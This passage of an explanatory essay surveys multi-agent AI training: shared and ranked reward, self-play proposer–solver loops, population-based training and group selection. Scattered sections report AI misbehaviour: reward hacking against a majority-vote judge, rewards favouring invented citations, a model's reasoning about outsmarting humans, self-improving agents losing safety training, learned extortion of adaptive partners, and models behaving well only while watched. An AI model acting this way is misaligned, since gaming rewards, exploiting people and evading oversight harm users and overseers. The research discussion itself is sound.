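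Agents in both games could also fire a beam that took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the agent it hit. In Cleanup, all the agents soon learned not to use it, including those rewarded only for their own apples. An agent that was hit lost points but kept collecting apples, so selfish agents gained nothing by attacking, and shared reward wasn't needed to stop them. In the earlier game Gathering, by contrast, hitting a rival removed it for a while and left more apples for the attacker.

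### Partners that develop private conventions

Agents that train together can also become too dependent on one another's habits. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. A hint that a card is red might come to mean "play this card" for one pair of agents and "throw it away" for another. Either convention can work, and shared reward doesn't favour the one a new partner would understand.

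Hengyuan Hu and colleagues found in 2020 that agents which scored almost perfectly with their training partners did very badly with agents from separate runs of the same method. All the agents were rewarded for the same result, so they failed because of poor coordination, not conflicting interests.

In *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) explain that an agent in ordinary self-play learns to work only with itself. Training with a variety of partners generally helps but takes more computation, so they measured how much an agent's reward depends on which policy its partner uses. For example, a car entering a roundabout needs to adapt to other drivers much more often than one on a quiet highway.

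They tested this measure in four simple games, each with several map layouts. Varied partners helped more in situations where the agents influenced one another more strongly. Giving those situations more of the training budget also produced better average results than dividing it equally.

Another remedy is to make arbitrary conventions fail during training. Hu and colleagues did this in Hanabi by randomly relabelling the colours for each player, so the agents couldn't rely on a special meaning for red. Jha and colleagues gave their language models random names in each attempt and shuffled the order in which each model saw its teammates. Random names and shuffling prevent rules such as "agent 1 always leads", but not conventions about the wording of messages. Agents' scores with their training partners can therefore overstate their skill, so a held-out test should include partners from other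 training runs.

### When a better model makes a worse teammate

In *Compositional RL*, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B to work with three larger language models that were kept fixed. They tested three ways of collaborating, such as debating answers, on each of eight tasks, for 24 combinations. In one condition, Qwen was rewarded for the system's final answer, while in others it trained alone and was rewarded for its own.

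Training alone usually improved the system too, in 19 or 21 of the 24 combinations depending on the training algorithm. But on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test, one version gained 6.2 percentage points on its own while the system it joined lost 3.6.

Training the model for the system's answer improved the system's performance in all 24 combinations, with average gains of 4.0 to 5.4 points. It also improved the model's own performance in 21 of them, so in this experiment the system's gains generally did not require a loss of individual skill.

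The gap was larger on a set of olympiad mathematics problems the models had not trained on. Training models on their own lowered the system's score by 20 or 25 points, while training them for the system's answer raised it by 7.5. The reported differences are all multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that the test had few questions, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

Suppose two models work on the same problems and the team succeeds if either is right. *CORE* (Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the team's advantage over its stronger member is exactly the share of problems that only the weaker member solves. If the stronger model solves 80 problems out of 100 and the weaker solves 60 of those 80, the team gains nothing. If the weaker model solves only 50, but 10 of them are problems the stronger model misses, the team solves 90. This helps to explain why a better model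 can fail to improve a team, since training the weaker model to solve more of the problems the stronger one already solves would raise only its own score.

*CORE* trains models to complement each other without giving them a shared reward. When one model solves a problem that another fails, the second model sees part of the solution and receives a bonus if it then succeeds. The model that provided the hint receives nothing extra, so neither can earn this bonus from its partner's work alone. Mishra and colleagues report that a trained pair solved 99.54% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, counting a problem as solved if either model was right. Achieving that accuracy in practice would require a way to pick the correct answer whenever the models disagree.

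*Compositional RL* does not show that the reward rule alone caused the difference between its conditions, because the models with individual reward had also trained without teammates. The comparison in *s3* isolates the reward rule better, since its agents could communicate under both rules. *Compositional RL* also trained only one model at a time, so it could not show whether several learning agents would free-ride on one another.

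### Teams of ten, a hundred and ten thousand agents

OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages and encourages them to reach objectives together. The newsletter Understanding AI reports this from interviews with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said this cooperation was very hard to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

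In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Brown gave less than 10% of the credit to the use of many agents and most of it to the underlying model. He had no evidence that the work required 10,000 agents, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. (OpenAI's agents had also divided up their work, unprompted, when they attacked Hugging Face in July.)

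Brown's account shows that OpenAI, a leading developer, considers cooperative training worthwhile. It provides little evidence about shared reward in particular, because he neither explained how OpenAI divides the reward among the agents nor compared the results with those of individual reward.

Anthropic's results also suggest that the benefits of larger teams diminish. According to Understanding AI, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic's report on its tests of the model) showed the largest improvement between one agent and ten, and much smaller gains beyond ten. When every team had two hours, a hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

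The search task in *s3* shows a similar pattern on a small scale. Four communicating agents did nearly as well as six that had trained and worked independently, and six communicating agents did nearly as well as eight independent ones. Still larger groups of independent agents almost always found the exit too, so communication mainly reduced the number of agents needed.

Communication becomes harder in larger teams. If an agent needs a message from every teammate and each message gets through correctly 90% of the time, it receives all of them 73% of the time in a team of four but only 21% of the time in a team of sixteen. In the number-sharing task, teams trained with four agents still did much better than the alternatives with twelve agents, but every method did poorly with sixteen.

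Teams may sometimes get better results than individual agents, as well as faster ones. Understanding AI describes a study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher on some tests even when the individuals had plenty of time and computing power. In one task, only the team reached the end. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that the speed of a team of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a hundred agents would work only about 10 to 25 times as fast as one.

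## Competing against one's own record

Sharing reward across a large team weakens the learning signal, so the proposal needs another way to push agents to improve. Self-play can do this, but only by giving the agent an opponent to defeat. A designer who wants to remove all rivalry from training has to make the agent compete against its own record. Premise 3 then depends on how far an agent can improve that way.

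### Ranked reward

Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, tried to give an agent working alone the evenly matched contests that AlphaZero gets from self-play. They tested this on bin packing, in which the agent tries to fit rectangles or boxes into the smallest possible container. A packing with no gaps scores 1. The method has five steps.

1. The agent packs 50 sets of items, using a neural network to guide a search through possible placements.
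2. The system adds the scores to a list of the agent's 250 most recent results.
3. It sets a threshold at a chosen percentile of the list. At the 75th percentile, about three-quarters of recent scores fall below the threshold.
4. A score above the threshold earns +1 and a score below it earns −1. A tie earns +1 or −1 at random, except that a perfect packing always earns +1.
5. The training algorithm updates the network, and the cycle repeats with new items.

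With a threshold at the 75th percentile, about a quarter of attempts succeed at first. As the agent improves, better scores fill the list and raise the threshold, so a score of 0.92 might earn +1 early in training and −1 later. The rule for ties matters because an agent that always earned +1 for matching the threshold could stop improving.

The percentile determines how often the agent wins. The formula for self-play, 4*P*(1 − *P*), gives a signal of 1 at the 50th percentile, 0.75 at the 75th and 0.36 at the 90th. But a higher threshold also separates the best results more clearly from the rest. Ranking can give +1 to a perfect packing and −1 to one that scores 0.96, although without ranking the perfect packing would receive only a slightly higher reward.

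During training on sets of 10 items, all three thresholds produced faster improvement than the raw score, and the 75th percentile worked best. Laterre and colleagues then tested the trained networks on new problems without the search. The table shows the networks' average scores.

| Reward used in training | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
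| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

Ranking helped a great deal with three-dimensional packing. It made little difference in two dimensions, where ranking at the 75th percentile did slightly worse than using the raw score, perhaps because there was little room to improve. With search on, the system also beat a standard packing rule and a search without a trained network. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved the 10-item problems perfectly but had difficulty finding any valid packing for larger sets within five minutes.

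These problems were all about equally hard, which suits the method. If difficulty varied, a mediocre solution to an easy problem could beat the record while an excellent solution to a hard one failed to, and training would reinforce the wrong choices.

A threshold can also encourage risk-taking. Suppose the threshold is 0.92, one packing method always scores 0.90, and another scores 0.95 three times in ten and 0.50 otherwise. The reliable method never earns +1, so training favours the risky one, although its average score is only 0.635.

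### Past selves and present attempts

Later researchers used self-competition for practical planning problems. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes a system trained to choose compression settings for online video. The system had to maximise quality without exceeding a target file size. This is much harder for some videos than for others, and a self-competition reward helped the system handle the variation. Its files were 6.28% smaller on average than those of a standard controller at the same quality. Because the standard controller was a different kind of program, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from self-competition.

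An agent can learn from its past score whether it did better, but not how to do better. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the score with a past version of the agent's policy. The agent plans its solution against strategies this earlier policy might use. It did better at finding short delivery routes and scheduling jobs on machines than every single-player version of the same algorithm tested, with half the search budget. On these problems, competing against a past policy seems to help training more than competing against a past score. The competition also remains harmless, since one agent's planned route can't block another's.

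GRPO also makes a model compete with itself, but it compares each answer with the model's other current answers to the same problem instead of with its past results. This avoids comparing easy problems with hard ones. The standard also rises as the model improves.

GRPO's wide use is the best evidence that training without an opponent can produce large improvements. Designers can put pressure on a model to improve without giving it a rival. But that pressure fades as the model masters its training problems, and a better way of scoring attempts can't prevent that.

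### Where do new problems come from?

*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of AlphaZero-style methods outside games, distinguishes two roles of an opponent in self-play. The opponent makes every other move, which creates new positions, and it helps determine the final reward. In self-competition, the agent's past performance determines the reward but creates no new positions.

This distinction leads to an argument that rewarding an agent for beating its own record cannot match rivalry as a source of improvement. Any fixed set of tasks has a best achievable result, and an agent that reaches it can't break its record again. In the solitary version of Go that Leibo and colleagues describe, a higher threshold wouldn't help a player who had already found the best arrangement of stones to improve, but an opponent would.

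The argument is right about a record by itself, but new problems don't have to come from a rival. A designer can keep adding harder tasks, or train a *proposer*, a model that sets problems for a *solver*. The solver can keep improving as long as the proposer finds problems that are new, useful and neither too easy nor too hard.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, show that this can work in principle. They model theorems as points in a network, with links between related theorems. The proposer moves at random from known theorems to neighbouring ones, which the solver tries to prove. If the network is well connected and the solver's training generalises as they assume, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially. Experiments are needed to test whether real language models meet those conditions.

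### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to both propose and solve problems. As proposer, the model writes short Python programs with inputs, and a computer runs each program twice to check that it works and gives the same output both times. As solver, the model predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits several examples. The computer checks the answer, so the method needs no human-written problems or solutions. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

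The solver earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it solves a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the proposer earns

1 − *p* if *p* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *p* is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer therefore earns no reward for tasks the solver always or never solves. It earns the most for tasks the solver solves only occasionally, even though the solver's own learning signal is strongest at a 50% success rate.

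This also brings back a limited form of rival reward, because the proposer gets more reward when the solver does worse, as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. The proposer can't sabotage the solver's work, but it can increase its reward by making problems difficult in unhelpful ways.

Qwen2.5-7B-Coder improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6. Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion parameters improved by 5.7 points, and one with 14 billion improved by 13.2. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved from 39.8 to 46.8, while its developer's instruction-trained version scored 46.7. Some of the improvement may therefore come from abilities that ordinary further training would also have brought out.

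Zhao and colleagues also ran a version in which the general-purpose model still proposed tasks but was trained only on the solver's attempts. This version scored 45.4, so about four-fifths of the gain didn't depend on rewarding the proposer. This supports the reply to the argument about new problems, because a growing set of tasks with reliable answers helped even without a reward for making them difficult.

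### R-Zero and its falling label quality

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried a similar method without a program to check the answers. They started with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers each problem ten times. The most common answer becomes the official one, whether or not it is right. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward is

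1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|

minus a penalty for writing similar problems. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. The Solver then trains on problems where between three and seven of its ten answers agree, and earns reward for matching the official answer.

Three rounds of this training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9. Training the same model on human-written problems with known answers raised the average to 50.6, so the self-made problems were nearly as useful. SPIRAL's competitive games improved the same model by 10.5 points, but on different tests, so these results don't show which method is better.

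Unlike in Absolute Zero, training the proposer mattered a great deal for this model. With an untrained Challenger, the model's score rose only to 45.0. For the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, an untrained Challenger still produced about two-thirds of the gain.

The official answers became less reliable as the problems got harder. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check samples from the first three rounds and found that the share of correct official answers fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The 4B model's performance peaked in the third round and dropped in the fourth, while the smallest model they tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round.

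Wrong answers don't fully explain the decline. In a separate check with a different model, the smallest Solver began to get worse when about 71% of its official answers were right, while the 4B Solver was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data may also make a model's output less varied or strengthen its existing biases.

They also tried using a single model for both roles. Its performance peaked after one round, and by the fourth only about a third of its official answers were right. They suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also used one model for both roles, but it had Python to correct the model's mistakes, so an independent check may matter more than separate models.

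### Why the loops stall

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a check matters by varying both the reward and the filter that selects training problems. Their solver had to predict what Python programs would print. The filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

With the filter, the solver's accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%. It reached 67% even when its reward depended only on agreement among its own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give consistent but wrong answers. One rewarded for correct answers also failed, because training filled up with programs that had no single correct output.

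Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward, but that depends on the kind of problem. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every program has exactly one output. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy instead of collapsing, while those rewarded for agreement got worse.

A filter prevents collapse but doesn't sustain learning. In Pu and colleagues' runs with a strict filter, accuracy improved quickly for about 160 steps and then more slowly as the solver practised on stored problems. Late in training, the solver still had a reliable checker, but fewer than 1% of the proposer's new problems qualified for use.

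Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that over long runs the proposer learns to write artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports early stagnation in R-Zero and suggests that it happens because language differs from games. A proposer can earn its reward without understanding why a question is hard, whereas a Go player usually has to find better moves to make the game harder for its opponent.

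Bailey and colleagues added a third role, a Guide, which scores problems by how natural they are and how relevant they are to a list of unsolved target problems. They tested this on mathematical proofs that a computer can check. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more problems than a model almost a hundred times larger solved with four attempts per problem. The smaller model had trained with those targets as a guide, so the comparison doesn't measure general ability. The result does show that such training can continue for much longer when the proposer has a worthwhile goal.

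*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for a problem when training on it would move the solver in a direction that also improves performance on a set of reference tasks. This fits the proposal's aim of cooperation better than a reward for the solver's failures, because the proposer gains by helping the solver. In the coding experiments, the method improved on Absolute Zero's average results in both coding and mathematics. In theorem proving, the proposer learned to copy the examples it saw. After the researchers gave extra weight to novelty, the method matched a difficulty-based reward's results with 40% less computing time.

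In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) think most of these systems stall because their new data stop containing patterns the model can learn. Problems that are too simple contain little to learn, and problems that are too hard look like random noise. They estimated the amount of learnable information during a small Absolute Zero-style experiment and found that it fluctuated sharply instead of rising. Their measure is new, so this evidence is preliminary.

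They also argue that a closed loop is limited by the information already in the model, so it needs outside sources of information. This is a good reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't show where the limit is. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet AlphaZero learned a great deal about the game by working out their consequences. A small outside source, such as a proof checker or a Python interpreter, might therefore support a long period of improvement.

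Several successors to these systems add outside sources. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions with a search engine, and rewards the proposer less for easy questions as the solver improves. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the proposer human-written examples and selects problems of medium difficulty for the solver. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role that writes code to draw pictures, so the model can practise visual reasoning without an existing set of images. These designs give the model more to learn from, which makes a rival less necessary.

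### Harms that remain without a rival

An agent trained on packing problems to beat its own record has no opponent to obstruct. But it may still learn to exploit the judge, and agents trained on language can develop other unwanted behaviour.

Pu and colleagues' solver is a clear example of the first problem. When it trained without the filter and was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote, its reward became almost perfect within about 200 steps while its accuracy approached zero. The solver learned to match the majority vote without solving the problems, and it did so without pressure from an opponent.

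A threshold can magnify a small advantage from cheating. Suppose a judge gives an honest essay 0.80 and an essay with invented citations 0.84. If the reward is the raw score, the dishonest essay earns only 0.04 more. If the reward depends on beating the agent's threshold of 0.82, the dishonest essay earns +1 and the honest one −1. As invented citations become common, the threshold rises, and the agent may have to exaggerate further to beat it.

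Open-ended tasks are especially vulnerable because no tool can check their answers the way Python can check code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that when a language model acts as judge, its competence limits the quality of the reward. Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero is difficult to apply to creative writing or dialogue, where no answer is objectively correct.

Direct evidence on safety is limited. While training Llama-3.1-8B with Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw worrying statements in the model's written reasoning. In one example, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need human oversight. An isolated example isn't enough to show that the training made the model more dangerous. *When Updating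 Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites more systematic research, including a study in which a group of self-improving agents, isolated from outside influence, gradually lost their safety training.

Own-record reward also fails to prevent harm when several agents depend on the same scarce resource. In the earlier example, two agents share 10 units of food. Each gets 5 by working, but an agent that obstructs a working partner gets 6 and leaves the partner with 1. Under ranked reward with a threshold of 4.5, scores of 5 and 6 both earn +1, so obstruction has no advantage.

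Once both agents regularly gather 5 units, however, the threshold rises to 5. Working then only ties the record and earns +1 or −1 at random, while obstruction reliably earns +1. Because the agents already gather all the available food, each can beat its record only at the other's expense. In the experiments with ranked reward, agents trained on separate problems, so those experiments could not have revealed this conflict.

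A designer could avoid it by keeping a record of the group's total instead. Obstruction reduces that total from 10 to 7, so it would earn −1. But the group can't gather more than 10 units either, so the agents would need a new task to keep improving.

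## Populations and teams: cooperation at one level, competition at another

A designer can also divide agents into groups, reward the members of each group for cooperating, and let the groups compete. The groups might be teams in the same match, or separate training runs from which the designer keeps the best. This removes rivalry between agents that work together but not between groups, so it only partly achieves the proposal's goal of removing rivalry. The harm that the remaining rivalry can do depends largely on whether the groups can interfere with one another.

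### How population-based training works

Population-based training has two loops. In the inner loop, each agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. In the outer loop, the system compares the agents and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. It copies both their networks and their *hyperparameters*, settings that the inner loop does not change, such as the size of each learning step.

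Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used this method at DeepMind to train agents for two-a-side football in a physics simulator:

1. The system creates 32 agents with random networks, random hyperparameters and equal Elo ratings.
2. For each match, it draws four agents at random and splits them into two teams. Each agent learns from the rewards it receives.
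3. After each match, the system updates the agents' ratings.
4. Once an agent has had enough time to learn, the system compares its rating with that of another randomly chosen agent.
5. If the first agent's expected win rate against the second is below 47%, which means that its rating is about 21 points lower, it receives a copy of the second agent's network. It also has an even chance of taking over each of the second agent's hyperparameters.
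6. The system then gives each of the new copy's hyperparameters a 10% chance of changing by about a fifth.
7. The matches resume and the cycle repeats.

An agent has to learn from 2 billion frames of play before its first comparison and from another 400 million before each later one. Without these waiting periods, copies of an early leader might fill the population before other agents had time to develop.

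Teammates win or lose together, so an agent can't get ahead of its teammate by letting it down. A free-rider may win with one strong partner, but teammates change from match to match, and over many matches its rating ends up lower because it weakens every team it joins. The outer loop therefore partly rewards individual contributions, even though teammates share the result of each match.

### Capture the Flag and simulated football

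In a 2019 paper, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind used population-based training to teach 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. Each had its own weights, which set how much reward it received for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. An inner loop trained each agent to earn that reward, while an outer loop kept the weights that helped teams win.

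In a tournament with 40 human players, the agents had an Elo rating of about 1600, compared with about 1300 for strong human players and 1050 for average ones. A 300-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 85%. The human players also rated the agents as more collaborative than human teammates.

The football agents received rewards for scoring and penalties for conceding. Because goals are rare at first, they also received small rewards for moving towards the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal. An agent that gives too much weight to the reward for moving towards the ball will just chase it, as these agents did early in training. The outer loop then reduced the relative weight of that reward and increased the weight the agents gave to goals further in the future.

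Accordingly, the agents spread out more, and passes of over 10 metres became as common as interceptions over the same distance. Liu and colleagues also tested an agent by giving it the ball with two opponents ahead and a teammate to one side. An early version always tried to dribble past the opponents, but a later version often passed, depending on where its teammate stood, although it had never been rewarded for passing.

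Both projects are good evidence that competition between teams can produce cooperation within them. They don't show that the competition was necessary, because neither trained similar teams on a task without opponents. They also provide little evidence about harm. The simulated footballers could not touch one another, so fouls were impossible, and tagging opponents is within the rules of Capture the Flag.

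Selecting agents by Elo rating can also favour the wrong ones if their results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. When Liu and colleagues compared ten teams from earlier training, the ratings predicted that one team would beat another 62% of the time, but the lower-rated team won or drew 59.7% of their matches.

### Does a larger population help?

McKee and colleagues tested population size separately, using a simpler version of Capture the Flag on a grid. Agents in each population trained together until their rewards stopped rising. In a population of one, an agent's teammates and opponents were copies of itself, so the experiment also tested whether adding other agents improves self-play.

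Larger populations did better in this game. The Elo rating rose from 751 for a population of one agent to 936 for two, 1042 for four, 1123 for eight and 1145 for sixteen. These ratings imply that a population of sixteen would have an expected score of 91% against a population of one, but only 53% against a population of eight. Larger populations also did better in Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a reward for cooking soup.

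In two other games, population size made no detectable difference. In Traffic Navigation, agents must reach their destinations without colliding. HarvestPatch, like Harvest, tempts each agent to take too many apples. McKee and colleagues measured variety as the chance that two agents would act differently in the same situation, and found that it increased with population size in all four games. Variety can prepare an agent for unfamiliar opponents and partners, but it did not reduce the temptation to overharvest in HarvestPatch.

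### How cooperation can spread when selfishness pays

Selection between groups can favour cooperation even if selfish agents do better inside every group. The *Price equation* shows how. George Price, a population geneticist, published it in 1970 and extended it to groups in 1972. Let *z* be 1 for a cooperative agent and 0 for a selfish one, and let *w* be the number of copies an agent leaves. If copies behave like their originals, then

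average *w* × change in average *z* = Cov(group average of *w*, group average of *z*) + average of Cov(*w*, *z*) within each group

The covariance, Cov, is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them. Larger groups count for more in both terms.

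Suppose there are two groups of ten agents. Agents leave more copies of themselves if they are in the group with more cooperative agents, but a selfish agent always leaves one more copy than a cooperative agent in the same group.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agents at first | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Copies per cooperative agent | 4 | 1 | |
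| Copies per selfish agent | 5 | 2 | |
| Cooperative agents afterwards | 32 of 42 (76%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The cooperative share falls in both groups but rises overall, because group A grows much faster. In the Price equation, the between-group selection term is +0.36 and the within-group term is −0.16, which add up to 0.20. The average agent leaves three copies, so the cooperative share rises by 0.20 ÷ 3, or about 7 percentage points.

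This advantage doesn't last if the groups stay separate. Suppose the number of copies each cooperative agent leaves is still five times its group's cooperative share, and each selfish agent leaves one more. The overall cooperative share peaks at 64% in the third generation and then falls. By then nearly every agent belongs to group A, so selection between groups has almost no effect, while the selfish share within group A keeps growing.

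A designer can prevent this by regrouping the agents so that cooperative ones are together, or by removing the advantage of selfishness within groups. If every agent leaves the average number of copies for its group, the second term is zero, and the cooperative share rises to 62% in one generation instead of 57%. Equalising copies within groups is the selection equivalent of fully shared reward. It is the best argument for combining cooperation inside groups with competition between them, though it works only as long as the groups differ.

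The Price equation is a method of accounting, so it can't predict which behaviours will succeed. The version above also assumes that agents change only through copying. In population-based training, the inner loop changes them too, which adds a third term. If the inner loop rewards agents for harming one another, that term could outweigh any effect of the outer loop.

### Muir's hens

William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, applied selection between groups to breeding hens. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can lower total production, because these hens also tend to peck and injure their cagemates.

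In 1982, Muir began to breed White Leghorns by cage instead. He housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports that annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. That was about the same as the 9.1% mortality of unselected hens that lived alone, with no cagemates to attack them.

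The number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of this increase came from survival, since the average hen lived for 348 days of the year instead of 169. The daily laying rate also rose, from 52 to 68 eggs per hundred live hens. Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation. Muir had made the hens both less harmful and more productive, which is the proposal's aim for AI agents.

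Muir's comparison group was unselected hens, so these figures alone don't show that selecting groups works better than selecting individuals. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) describe the earlier work on hens as a direct comparison that started from the same base population. They report that individual selection reduced the hens' survival.

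Muir and colleagues also tested part of the explanation with quail. They ran two programmes that used the same formula to choose the heaviest birds for breeding, but one housed birds with relatives and the other mixed families. When relatives shared a cage, a bird's estimated breeding value also reflected how its family members treated one another. Birds in family cages gained 1.30 grams per round of breeding, compared with 0.13 grams in mixed cages, and their mortality was 6.6%, compared with 8.5%. The team calculated that selection could achieve nearly the best possible results even if the group's performance counted for only 20% of the selection criterion.

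Most AI training lacks several features that made Muir's experiment work. His families of hens lived in separate cages, so one family could not gain by attacking another. Teams of agents in the same match can gain this way. Muir's measure also included the harm he wanted to reduce, because dead hens lay no eggs. A team of language models, however, might complete more tasks by misleading a customer and lose no score for it.

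Reinforcement learning can make an agent more aggressive within a single generation if aggression earns reward, whereas pecking a cagemate doesn't change a hen's genes. A designer therefore can't rely on selection between groups to correct a bad reward rule in the inner loop. A capable model might also behave well only while someone is comparing it with others, whereas hens don't change their behaviour because a breeder is counting eggs.

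Selection between groups is also expensive. It uses only information about which groups did better, so it needs many groups, and few developers could afford to train dozens of large language models from scratch and discard most of them. Rejecting whole families also leads to inbreeding in hens, as Muir and colleagues note, and population-based training can lose variety in a similar way. Copying networks is much easier than breeding hens, though. A group of exact copies resembles a very closely related family, so selection between such groups could be especially effective.

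### Cooperation across generations of language models

Agents can also inherit strategies as written text. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. In each run, twelve agents based on the same language model played a game in which one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice that amount. The giver saw some of the recipient's earlier choices, so a generous agent could earn a good reputation and receive more from others.

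After a series of rounds, the six richest agents survived into the next generation, joined by six new agents that read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative and much richer. Agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved far less, and those based on GPT-4o remained uncooperative. When the agents could also pay to punish one another, only the Claude agents used this to become richer still.

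Each run had only one group, so there was no selection between groups. The agents competed to be in the richest half and received no shared reward. Cooperation could spread only if generous agents received enough in return, which apparently depended on each model's initial strategies. Even the Claude agents did much better in some runs than in others. All three models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that the same selection rule can have opposite effects on different models.

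The models' weights did not change during these runs, so the results show how models use inherited advice. A developer could use the same procedure to choose instructions for a team, but would need to check that the instructions also work with unfamiliar partners.

### Self-interested agents and a mixed pool of partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained the agents' networks and also obtained cooperation without shared reward. Their agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, and each was rewarded only for its own points. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed programs. Each program cooperated with randomly chosen probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

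Weis and colleagues trained agents that had to work out from a partner's moves which kind of partner they were facing. With both of the training methods tried, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another. They ended up defecting when they trained only against another learning agent, or when the researchers told them at the start whom they were playing.

The explanation involves *extortion*, a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for a partner but keeps most of the benefit. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two working agents score 5 each, an agent that obstructs a working partner scores 6 while the partner scores 1, and two obstructors score 2 each. Suppose an extortioner works in two rounds out of three as long as its partner always works, and always obstructs once its partner stops. A partner that always works averages 3.67 per round, while the extortioner averages 5.33.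 If the partner refused to work, it would soon score only 2 per round, so an adaptable partner learns to keep working despite the unfair split.

Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. Agents that trained against the fixed programs learned to find the best response to a new partner within a single game. When the researchers froze one of these adaptable agents and trained another against it, the new agent learned extortion. When they then trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both came to cooperate as they adapted.

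This result offers designers an alternative to shared reward, at least in a simple game with small networks. Training with varied partners taught the agents to respond to whoever they met, and that made cooperation earn more reward. The result is less reassuring about harm, because the agents cooperated only after learning to exploit partners that adapt to them. People also adapt, so an agent that cooperates with equally skilled agents might still take advantage of a person or a weaker system.

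### Alignment by socialization

A group may also contain only copies of one agent, and selection then operates on the whole line of copies. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, draft, November 2026) presents a mathematical model of this case. In the model, all copies of an agent face the same situation at the same time, and each must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Only the copies that choose the rewarded action reproduce.

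Suppose the task action earns the reward in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, because it then succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the whole line dies out the first time that conduct earns the reward. If a fraction *p* of the copies choose the task, the line's long-run growth depends on

0.8 × log *p* + 0.2 × log(1 − *p*)

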